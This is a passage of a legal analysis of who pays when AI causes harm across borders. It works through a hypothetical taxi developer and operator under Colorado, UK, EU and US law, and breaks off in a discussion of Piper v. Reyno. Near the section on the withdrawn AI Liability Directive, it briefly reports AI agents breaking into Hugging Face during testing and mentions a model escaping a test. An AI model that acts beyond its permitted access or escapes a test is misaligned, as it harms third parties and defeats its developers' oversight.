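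O can also spread the loss. If each of its 200 taxis gives 20 rides a day, the fleet gives 1.46 million rides a year, and an unrecovered 600,000 comes to about 0.41 per ride. This is a strong practical argument for joint and several liability. The rule is still hard on O, which pays three times its own share, and a smaller operator might not survive it.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

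Colorado has adopted a rule of relative fault for some AI cases. In May 2026, the state's General Assembly replaced its earlier AI law with Senate Bill 26-189, which will apply to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The bill's liability section covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws when an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone, but it does not cover traffic accidents.

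A court must allocate fault between the developer and the operator. The section does not create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law allows it. It also does not reduce what a claimant can recover unless existing law does so.

For instance, suppose a Canadian company sells a tenant-screening tool to a landlord in Denver, and the tool unlawfully disadvantages a disabled applicant. If the damages are US$100,000 and the company is 60% at fault, the applicant can collect US$40,000 from the landlord. The applicant has to pursue the company for the other US$60,000, unless existing law makes the landlord jointly liable.

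The developer is liable only if the landlord used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. This list is broad enough that a developer would have difficulty denying responsibility for a use its own salespeople had suggested. But an operator that invents a new use may be the only defendant.

The section voids any agreement that would protect a company from liability for its own part in the discrimination. It makes an exception for a developer that met its disclosure duties and whose customer used the system in an unforeseen way. Companies may still buy insurance against these claims.

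### How mock jurors reassigned an AI system's blame

Any rule of relative fault depends heavily on the percentage of fault assigned to each party, and juries often set these percentages in American injury trials. Nguyen and colleagues investigated what happens when jurors want to blame the AI system itself, which has no legal personality and cannot pay anyone. Their November 2026 study used 199 American participants recruited through the research website Prolific.

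Each participant read two of four stories about accidental harm. The stories involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.
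3. They learned how particular legal rules would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more.

Of the 190 participants whose answers to both stories passed an attention check, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. They gave 97 sets of percentages that blamed the AI. In 73% of those sets, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in the second phase, rather than all of it going to the company.

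Part of this is arithmetic, because all the other percentages rise if a participant removes the AI and keeps everyone else's fault in the same proportions. Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this and found that the victim or user still received extra blame in 27% of cases. One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, that participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. On a loss of 1,000,000, the victim's compensation would fall from 900,000 to 750,000.

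The 27% figure is more useful than the 73% figure, which counts blame as misplaced whenever the company doesn't take all of it. Whether the company should take all of it is the question in dispute. The researchers also wrote two of the stories so that the company had no causal role, although participants blamed the AI less often in those.

In the third phase, participants rarely changed their percentages enough to move a party across a legal threshold. This happened in 10 of 258 cases among participants who had learned about such a threshold, and in 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that, under joint and several liability, few jurors would invent fault by a company to get the victim paid. They recommend this form of liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly.

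The evidence for that is encouraging but fairly thin. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but the results for one were compatible with an increase of almost 15 percentage points in findings for the victim. The participants also decided individually from short descriptions, while real jurors hear evidence and discuss it.

The study's participants were not asked to divide fault between a developer and an operator. Nguyen and colleagues assume that two companies will mostly settle this by contract. If D never came to court, a jury might shift some of D's blame to O or the pedestrian in much the same way, but nobody has tested this.

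### When an operator has no strict liability

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on who is liable under English law when AI causes harm. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding but will probably influence judges, who have decided few such cases.

Outside special regimes such as the one for automated vehicles, an operator in England generally has to pay only if it was careless. A court would ask whether it had tested the system adequately, put safeguards in place and monitored the risks. Strict product liability is of limited use because it mostly covers physical goods. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's conclusion that otherwise, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means that the victim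 bears it.

Replacing an employee with software can reduce the harm an operator has to pay for. An employer is liable for an employee's careless work even if it chose and supervised the employee well. The taskforce concluded that nobody can have this kind of liability for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. If a warehouse company's clerk carelessly misreads a label and sends out the wrong chemical, the company is liable. If software makes the same mistake, the victim has to find a person or company whose carelessness caused it.

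Some operators cannot use this argument. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot pass to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a hospital is likely to be liable for harm from an AI tool even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. According to Mills & Reeve, the hospital can then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 if the developer was at fault. For these patients, the result is close to Dubai's rule for taxis.

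### What a contract can move

The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability among the companies in an AI supply chain. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, which describes the draft statement, lists the usual terms. D and O might agree on these:

- a warranty, in which D promises that each update will work safely with every setting on O's panel
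- an indemnity, in which D promises to reimburse O for claims that faulty software causes
- a limitation or cap, such as a maximum of 200,000 for each accident
- an exclusion, under which D pays nothing if O used a setting outside the permitted range.

With this cap, O would pay the pedestrian 900,000 and recover 200,000 from D, if the cap also applied to any claim O could bring outside the contract. O would therefore bear 700,000 for an accident in which it was 30% at fault, compared with 300,000 without the cap. If D's exclusion applied, O would bear all 900,000.

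The contract does not reduce the pedestrian's claim, because the pedestrian never agreed to it. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the similar example of a patient harmed because a doctor relied on an AI diagnosis. The patient can sue in negligence, whatever the hospital and the software company have agreed. A contract may still affect the patient indirectly if it leaves the hospital with a loss it cannot afford.

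Whittaker (2026) writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that companies are free to divide the risk as they like, but that how negotiations work in practice is a different issue. O is buying 200 taxis, so it might get D to raise the cap. A clinic that subscribes to a hosted system on standard terms probably has to accept whatever cap the developer offers. The cap may then depend more on bargaining power than on who can prevent the accident.

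### Gaps in the insurance

Because motor insurance is compulsory, the pedestrian is better protected than most victims of AI. British law does not let an insurer use the policy's terms to avoid paying the pedestrian, and Bracewell reports that federal traffic law in the United Arab Emirates similarly prohibits policies from restricting cover for injury or damage that a vehicle causes. Insurers usually have more freedom to write exclusions into the policies that hospitals, landlords and employers rely on. In January 2026, for example, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If an operator's policy contains one, the victim may be able to collect only what the operator can afford.

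A contract can create another gap in insurance cover, because liability policies often exclude obligations that a company took on only by agreement. If O promised to reimburse D for all claims involving altered settings, O's insurer might cover O's own 300,000 share but refuse the 600,000 that O owed only because of the promise. If O had given up its right to claim against D, O's insurer could also be unable to recover money from D, since an insurer that pays O's debt normally takes over only the rights O has.

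D may be insured only for accidents in its home country, as PIP was, or only for lawsuits brought there. D could then indemnify O only from D's own assets. Before signing, O can check that the policy covers both accidents and lawsuits in country B, and require D to report any change in cover.

The sum insured may also be too small for a fault that affects every customer at once. Clyde & Co warn that one defect in a widely used system can produce many claims, and that insurers may struggle to decide whether they arose from one event or several. Suppose D's policy pays at most 5 million a year, and a single update injures 20 people in five countries. If D's share of each claim averages 600,000, it owes 12 million in total, and the policy would cover an average of only 250,000 per person. O might have checked that 5 million was enough for its own fleet without knowing how many other fleets depended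 on the same policy.

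## When must the foreign developer pay for the harm?

In Dubai, Germany and Britain, the operator or an insurer pays victims first, and the foreign developer bears none of the loss unless someone can bring a claim against it. Such a claim requires a law that makes the developer liable to people it has no contract with. Ideally, a company in the country where the AI is operated would also have to answer for the developer.

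The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, provides both. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to new products from 9 December 2026. Every member state must pass national laws that bind companies to it. With a few exceptions, those laws can be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive.

Suppose country B is in the EU and country A is not. D sells the taxis to O through I, an importer in B, and has appointed R, a small consultancy in B, as its authorised representative.

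### When is software defective?

Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), but the new directive includes it by name. Under the preamble, software counts whether it is hosted or installed in a car, regardless of how it is supplied, and the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information is not a product, so an e-book with a dangerous recipe falls outside the directive. So does free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a model as a hobby is therefore exempt, but a company that sells a product built on that model is not.

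Liability is strict. The pedestrian has to show that the taxi was defective, but not that D was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the design and the instructions, which for a taxi would include the settings panel
- any use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee
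- the effect of the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after the sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products that connect to it
- official safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall.

D could foresee that a customer with narrow streets would reduce the passing gap, since the setting exists for that purpose. D would therefore have trouble arguing that the public should expect safety only at the factory settings. However, if D releases better prediction software in the spring, that alone does not make the winter version defective.

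### Whom can the pedestrian claim from?

| Party | When it is liable for a defective product | In the taxi case |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always, unless it proves one of the directive's defences | D |
| Maker of a component | If the manufacturer built the component in, or agreed to this, and the component made the product defective | For example, the company that made a faulty sensor |
| Importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | I |
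| Authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU | R |
| Fulfilment service, which stores, packs or sends goods it does not own | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has neither an importer nor a representative there | Nobody, because I and R exist |
| Distributor | If the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month | Nobody, for the same reason |

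The pedestrian can collect the full compensation from any of D, I and R, whatever their order in the table, because all three are liable from the start. Only the fulfilment service and the distributor are fallbacks. Some online marketplaces are in the same position as distributors.

If a carmaker had built the taxis around D's software, the carmaker would be the manufacturer and D the maker of a component. The pedestrian could then claim from the carmaker as well as D. A digital service can also be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A live map feed that the taxis cannot drive without would count, so its provider could be liable for an error in it.

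In the earlier example, a court valued the injury at 1,000,000 and found D 60% at fault, O 30% and the pedestrian 10%. Under the directive, a court can reduce compensation for the victim's own fault but not for a third party's, so O's share would not reduce what I or R owes. Either could have to pay 900,000 even though it did not contribute to the accident. It could then try to recover the money from D and, if national law allows, from O. The cap D agreed with O would not limit the pedestrian's claim either.

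R faces more legal risk than a medical device manufacturer's representative, because a defect is enough to make R liable even if D has met all its obligations. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a manufacturer's written mandate to carry out specified tasks, and a representative appointed under the AI Act seems to fit this definition. Victims may therefore be entitled to compensation from that representative, even though the AI Act itself gives them no claim against the representative.

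However, as under device law, R doesn't have to have minimum capital or insurance, so it may be unable to pay. If the liable companies are insolvent, member states may use a compensation scheme to pay victims, but they don't have to set one up.

If O had bought the taxis directly from D, it might be unclear whether there was an importer. The directive defines an importer as whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time. O could argue that it only used the taxis and did not supply them to anyone. The pedestrian would then depend on R, or on O's separate liability as an operator.

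The directive also lets an insurer that has taken over the victim's rights, by law or by contract, bring the victim's claim. O's motor insurer could therefore compensate the pedestrian and then claim from I or R in country B without proving that D was careless. If the importer is solvent, the objection that operators cannot recover money from foreign developers is much weaker in the EU.

### Why D remains liable for its updates

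Manufacturers have long been able to defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they sold the product. The directive keeps this defence but largely removes it for products within the "manufacturer's control".

D has control over a change that it makes, authorises or consents to, such as a new component, an update or a modification of the vehicle. It also has control if it is able to supply updates, either itself or through another company. D can send its taxis new software over the mobile network, so it is still in control years after delivery. As long as this lasts, D cannot use the defence for a defect that comes from:

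- its software, including updates
- the absence of an update that the taxi needed to stay safe
- a connected digital service
- a substantial modification within its control.

D can therefore be liable for doing nothing. Suppose D learns in March that its software misjudges people who are half hidden, sends no correction, and a taxi hits someone in June. D could not escape liability by proving that the taxi met every expectation on the day O bought it. If D had sent the correction and O had refused to install it, D would have a good argument that no update was lacking.

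Control also affects the date used to judge whether the product was safe enough. A court normally considers what safety people could expect when the product went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control after that, the relevant date is when its control ended. The defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect also takes into account what could be discovered throughout the period of control. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence, and can exclude it for particular kinds of product if they justify doing so. The same undiscoverable fault could therefore make D liable in one EU country but not in another.

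The developer of a hosted system has control because it can change the system at any time. Control is harder to establish with open weights. If a company releases a model commercially and posts a corrected file a year later, it is debatable whether the company was able to "supply" an update to users it could not identify and who had no obligation to install it.

I doubt many developers would give up remote updates to limit their liability under the rule. A driverless taxi that nobody can correct would be hard to sell and probably hard to license, and the developer would still be liable for any defects the taxi had at delivery.

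### When does O take D's place?

A company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety rules, such as those in the AI Act for high-risk systems, determine what is substantial. Where they set no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of one or increases the risk.

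O would probably not become a manufacturer by narrowing the gap. D put the setting on the panel, which looks like consent, so the change stayed within D's control even if it was substantial. D would then be liable for the defect that the narrower gap and the update produced together. Under device law and the AI Act, by contrast, O might acquire a manufacturer's duties by choosing a value that D had never assessed.

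Now suppose that O, without D's knowledge, hires an engineering firm to bypass the panel and set a gap half as wide as the smallest one D allows. O or the firm could be liable as a manufacturer, except for defects in parts of the taxi that the change did not affect. D could argue that the defect arose after delivery and outside its control. If D's update was also defective and contributed to the accident, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from either D or the modifier.

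O's lawyers might still draw two arguments from the directive's definitions. The first is that D keeps control of the taxis for as long as it can send updates, so no change is outside its control. Taken literally, the definition allows this reading, but the rule on modifiers would then hardly ever apply to connected products. It seems more natural to ask whether D agreed to the particular change.

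The other argument concerns "putting into service", which the directive defines as a product's first commercial use in the EU when nobody has already placed it on the market. O had already bought the taxis from I. If O altered them and kept running them, it could claim that it had neither supplied them nor put them into service. A court might answer that a substantially modified taxi is in effect a new product. The directive supports that answer by restarting the usual 10-year limit on claims when a substantially modified product goes on the market or into service.

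### How can the pedestrian prove a defect?

The pedestrian has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. This is a lot to ask of somebody who has never seen the software, so the directive tells courts to presume some of it. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm
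- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A taxi that drives onto an empty pavement in good weather has obviously malfunctioned. It is less clear whether the taxi that hit the pedestrian malfunctioned, because a careful human driver might also have hit somebody who stepped out from behind a van.

The court must also presume the defect or its causal role if the claimant shows that it is likely and the case is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult for the claimant. Suppose O recorded two near misses beside parked vehicles in the month before D's update and 19 in the week after it. That might well be enough to show that a defect was likely, even though it would not reveal what went wrong in the code.

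If the pedestrian has established a defect, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm, the court must also presume that it caused the harm. D can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could use the taxi's sensor records to show that a layer of mud hid the pedestrian from every camera, and that the same software stopped in time when the cameras were clean. The presumptions put the burden of explaining the accident on D, which usually has the best records. I and R may find this harder, because they face the same claim but do not have D's engineers.

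### Losses that the directive does not cover

The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It also covers financial losses that result from these. The pedestrian could recover wages lost to a broken leg and the price of a shattered phone. According to Januschewsky, the old rules deducted the first €500 from compensation for property damage, but the directive does not.

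The directive excludes property used only for work, data used for professional purposes, and the defective product itself. O could not use the directive to recover the cost of repairing its taxi or the fares it lost while the fleet was off the road. It would have to rely on its contract with D for these.

The directive also excludes purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as purchases by themselves. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it is not at fault, but not for lost money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool would normally get nothing under the directive either, although discrimination law may help. Many of the most likely harms from AI are of this kind, so the new rules will change little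 for many victims.

### Which products and countries are ready on 9 December 2026?

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern earlier ones. If D delivered 100 taxis in November 2026 and another 100 in January 2027, identical cars in O's fleet would come under different laws. Someone hit by a November taxi could still claim from the importer, but could not rely on the new rules that make representatives liable and let courts presume a defect. The victim might also first have to argue that software is a product.

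If D sends one update to all 200 taxis in February 2027, it is unclear whether the new law would cover the older 100. A victim could argue that the update is a new product or that it substantially modified the taxi. D would reply that an update is just a component of a taxi that was already on the market.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their national laws. Germany's parliament adopted a new act on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Its justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website on 4 December.

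A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so this delay could matter to an injured person. Someone hit by a new taxi in Munich could claim from the developer's representative. Someone hit in Vienna might have to rely on Austria's 1988 act, which the courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as the act's wording allowed. Januschewsky advises Austrian software companies to behave as if the new law already applied. This seems sensible because the government has little freedom to change the law's content.

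The European Commission can press countries that miss a directive's deadline to act. In September 2026, it sent formal notices to most member states over missed deadlines for other directives and gave them two months to respond (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). This may speed up the legislation, but it does not compensate anyone injured in the meantime.

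### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability does not cover. It would have helped victims prove claims based on fault, but would not have introduced strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive.

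The European Parliament debated this on 22 October 2026, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split among the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the liability proposal "a big mistake" and asked for its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

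On the other side, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said that the EU already had a complete rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which were not yet in force. Kokalari had led Parliament's work on the amendments that delayed some of those parts. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also said at a summit in Dublin that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But in Jahangir's interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, listed the German member Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, among those who see gaps in the law.

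Kokalari has a point that companies need time to absorb one set of rules before they get another. But the AI Act mainly lets authorities supervise and fine companies, and victims do not receive the fines. The comparison with a phone charger is also imperfect, because from December the law treats defective AI that injures someone much as it treats a defective charger.

The stronger reason for a new act is harm caused during testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Product Liability Directive would probably not compensate a company in that position, because it compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which may be true of a model that escapes during a test. OpenAI's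 chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Claims against developers in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and a pedestrian there would usually consider two claims against D. In a negligence claim, the pedestrian would argue that D failed to take reasonable care, for instance by testing its update only with the factory gap when it knew that customers could change the gap. A design-defect claim is about the taxi itself. In many states, the pedestrian would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk, such as software that returns to the factory gap after every update.

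D will probably answer both claims by arguing that O decided to narrow the gap. An American court has already considered a similar defence from a developer, though in a case about jobs rather than injuries.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, a California company, supplies software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In 2023, he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

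Workday argued that anti-discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was only a software vendor. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let much of the case continue. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the federal statutes' definition of an employer includes "any agent" of an employer. If Workday's customers had handed the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software, Workday could be liable as their agent.

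Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers unknowingly buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. So without liability for agents, it seemed that nobody would be liable.

The theory does not cover a company whose software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent. Lin also dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

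In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's anti-discrimination law did not protect people outside California who were applying for jobs in other states and countries. She did so because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its Californian headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She had earlier called Workday's position "odd", since it seemed to imply that the company should instead answer to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). If country A took the same approach, D's own national law could protect people its software harmed abroad.

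No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse permission for wider class actions, which it says could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that recruiters make the final decisions. Workday also says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them.

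Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. I find this comparison weak, because people who join such a lawsuit are mostly people who did not get the job. The number of employers without the features matters more, because someone who applied only to those employers cannot blame the features for the result. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

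### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal claim against AI developers. Victims could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover many cases that the EU directive leaves out.

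Before offering its system in the United States, a foreign developer would have to appoint an agent there to receive lawsuits. The agent would have to be a permanent resident and accept the role in writing, and the Attorney General would publish a register of agents. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed an agent. The pedestrian would not have to deliver court papers abroad, but the agent, unlike R, would not be liable for the harm.

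Under the bill, if the developer were insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the operator could be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been, and could then seek reimbursement. If the developer came to court and could pay, the judge would have to dismiss the operator from the case on request, unless the operator had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A use the developer intended would not count as substantial modification or intentional misuse.

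O used a setting that D had provided, so it could probably leave the case once D appeared in court with enough money to pay the damages. If D stayed away, O could also have to pay for the harm caused by D's defective update, so it would have a strong reason to check D's finances and American agent before buying the taxis. The bill would also prevent D from unreasonably limiting its liability through its contract with O.

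In mid-2026, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, listed five sponsors for the bill and no action since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Blackburn's office has drafted a much broader AI bill that copies this bill's structure, including the registration of foreign developers.

Other proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

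According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on the draft's wording, victims could gain a federal standard but lose state rules such as Colorado's. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict and let states keep stronger protections.

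## Which court can hear the claim, and will its judgment be enforced abroad?

The pedestrian may have a good claim against D and still collect nothing. A court must first have jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against a company in another country. It must then decide whether to apply its own law or another country's. If the pedestrian wins and D doesn't pay, the pedestrian has to persuade a court in country A, where D keeps most of its money, to enforce the judgment.

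Even if a court in country B accepts the case and awards 900,000, a court in A could refuse to enforce the judgment. The pedestrian's lawyer should therefore find out where D has assets before deciding where to sue.

### Suing a foreign developer in the European Union

If D were based in one EU country and the accident happened in another, jurisdiction would be fairly simple. The EU's main regulation on jurisdiction, Brussels I, lets a victim sue a company in its home country. For a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract), the victim can instead sue where the harmful event occurred. Cartel Damage Claims, a company that pursues compensation claims, quotes the Court of Justice's view that this covers both the place of the damage and the place of the event that caused it. The pedestrian could sue in either place.

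That rule applies only to defendants based in the EU. If country A is outside the EU, Brussels I mostly leaves jurisdiction over D to the national law of the country where the victim sues. German law, for instance, allows a tort claim at the place of the wrong, which German courts take to include the place of injury, so someone hit by a driverless taxi in Munich could probably sue a Chinese developer there.

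An exception generally lets consumers sue at home if a foreign company directs its business at their country and makes a contract with them. This could help someone who pays for a foreign chatbot. It would not help a taxi passenger, because it leaves out ordinary transport contracts. It also would not help the pedestrian, who has no contract with D.

### Whose law applies?

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the EU's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, to choose which country's law applies to most tort claims. They may have to apply the law of a country outside the EU.

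Under the general rule in Article 4, a court applies the law of the country where the damage occurred, even if the cause arose elsewhere. If the victim and the defendant have their habitual residence in the same country, that country's law applies instead. The court can depart from both rules if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. The law of B would normally govern the pedestrian's claim against O as the taxi's operator.

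Article 5 has a separate rule for damage caused by a product. The court goes through these countries in order and stops at the first one where the product was on sale:

1. the country where the victim habitually lived at the time of the damage
2. the country where somebody acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred.

The rule on a shared country of residence takes priority over this list, and the exception for a manifestly closer connection also applies. Suppose O's taxi injures four people in B.

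| Injured person | Law for the claim against D | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resident of B | B | The victim lives where D sells the taxi |
| Tourist from country E, where D also sells it | E | The victim lives where D sells the taxi |
| Tourist from country F, where D does not sell it | B | O acquired the taxi in B |
| Tourist from A | A | D and the victim are based in the same country |

The tourist from E would bring two claims for one accident, against D under E's law and against O under B's law. The difference in law could matter a good deal if B requires courts to presume a defect in complex cases and E does not.

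The law of D's own country applies if D could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market the taxi, or a product of the same type, in the country that the list selects. D cannot use this defence in B, where it supplied 200 taxis. A company would have a better argument if a dealer had exported its old taxis to a country it refused to supply, though continuing to send those taxis updates would weaken that argument. A developer that publishes open weights to the whole world could hardly claim that it did not foresee their use in a particular country, but it might argue that offering a free download is not marketing.

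Even when B's law governs the claim, the court must take some account of the safety rules in force where the harmful act took place. D could therefore point out that it tested the update as A's rules required. That might help D against a claim of carelessness, but it would help less against a claim of strict liability.

Rome II does not cover privacy claims, which matter in many AI disputes. It also leaves older treaties in place. France and Spain, for example, still apply Hague conventions from the 1970s to traffic accidents and product liability, so a court in Madrid might not follow the list above.

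### When can an American court hear the case?

An American court can hear almost any claim against a company that is based in its state. The Panamanian patients' suit failed in Texas because Multidata was based in Missouri. A foreign manufacturer is usually not based in any American state, so the victim must show that the claim is connected to something the manufacturer did in, or aimed at, the state where the victim sues. Three Supreme Court cases have shaped this test.

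*Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987) began with a motorcycle crash in California. The rider sued the Taiwanese manufacturer of a tyre tube, which tried to recover its costs from Asahi, the Japanese maker of the tube's valve. The rider then settled, leaving only the dispute between the two companies. The US Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable to make Asahi defend itself in California. The justices could not agree on whether Asahi had a sufficient connection with the state merely because it knew that its valves ended up there.

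In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a metal-shearing machine cut off four of a worker's fingers in New Jersey. Its English manufacturer sold to the United States through an independent distributor in Ohio, and no more than four of its machines had reached New Jersey. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey could not hear the claim, though the justices in the majority gave two different sets of reasons. A company could seek customers throughout the United States and still avoid the courts of the state where its machine injured someone.

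*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) was better for victims. Ford argued that courts in Montana and Minnesota could not hear claims about two crashes there because it had designed, built and first sold the cars involved elsewhere. The Court rejected this argument because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years, and the victims lived and were injured there.

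If country B were an American state, D's position would look more like Ford's than J. McIntyre's, because D supplied 200 taxis and still sends them software. Jurisdiction would be less certain if O had bought two taxis from an independent dealer in another state. Even then, the pedestrian could point to the software updates, an argument the injured worker in New Jersey did not have. It would probably be much harder to sue a foreign developer over open weights that someone in the state had downloaded without its knowledge. The agent for lawsuits proposed in the AI LEAD Act would at least give victims someone in America to serve with court papers.

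### Piper Aircraft v. Reyno

The pedestrian could avoid most of these problems by suing D at home in A. But under the doctrine of forum non conveniens, an American court that has jurisdiction can still dismiss a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Forum Non Conveniens* explains that Congress reduced the need for the doctrine within the United States by letting federal courts transfer cases to each other. They cannot transfer a case to a foreign court, so the doctrine remained important for foreign accidents.

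The leading case is *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1981. It arose from the crash of a small charter aircraft in the Scottish Highlands in July 1976, on a flight from Blackpool to Perth. The pilot and all five passengers died. They were all Scottish, and nobody witnessed the crash.

Piper had built the aircraft in Pennsylvania, and Hartzell had made its propellers in Ohio. The aircraft was registered in Britain. A British company owned and maintained it, and a Scottish air taxi service operated it. The makers and the operator were thus in different countries, much like D and O.

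British investigators first suggested that a mechanical failure in the plane or a propeller had caused the aircraft to spin. Hartzell asked for a review, and after a nine-day hearing a three-member board found no evidence of defective equipment and thought the pilot might have been at fault. He had obtained his commercial licence only three months earlier, and was flying over high ground well below the minimum height in his company's manual.

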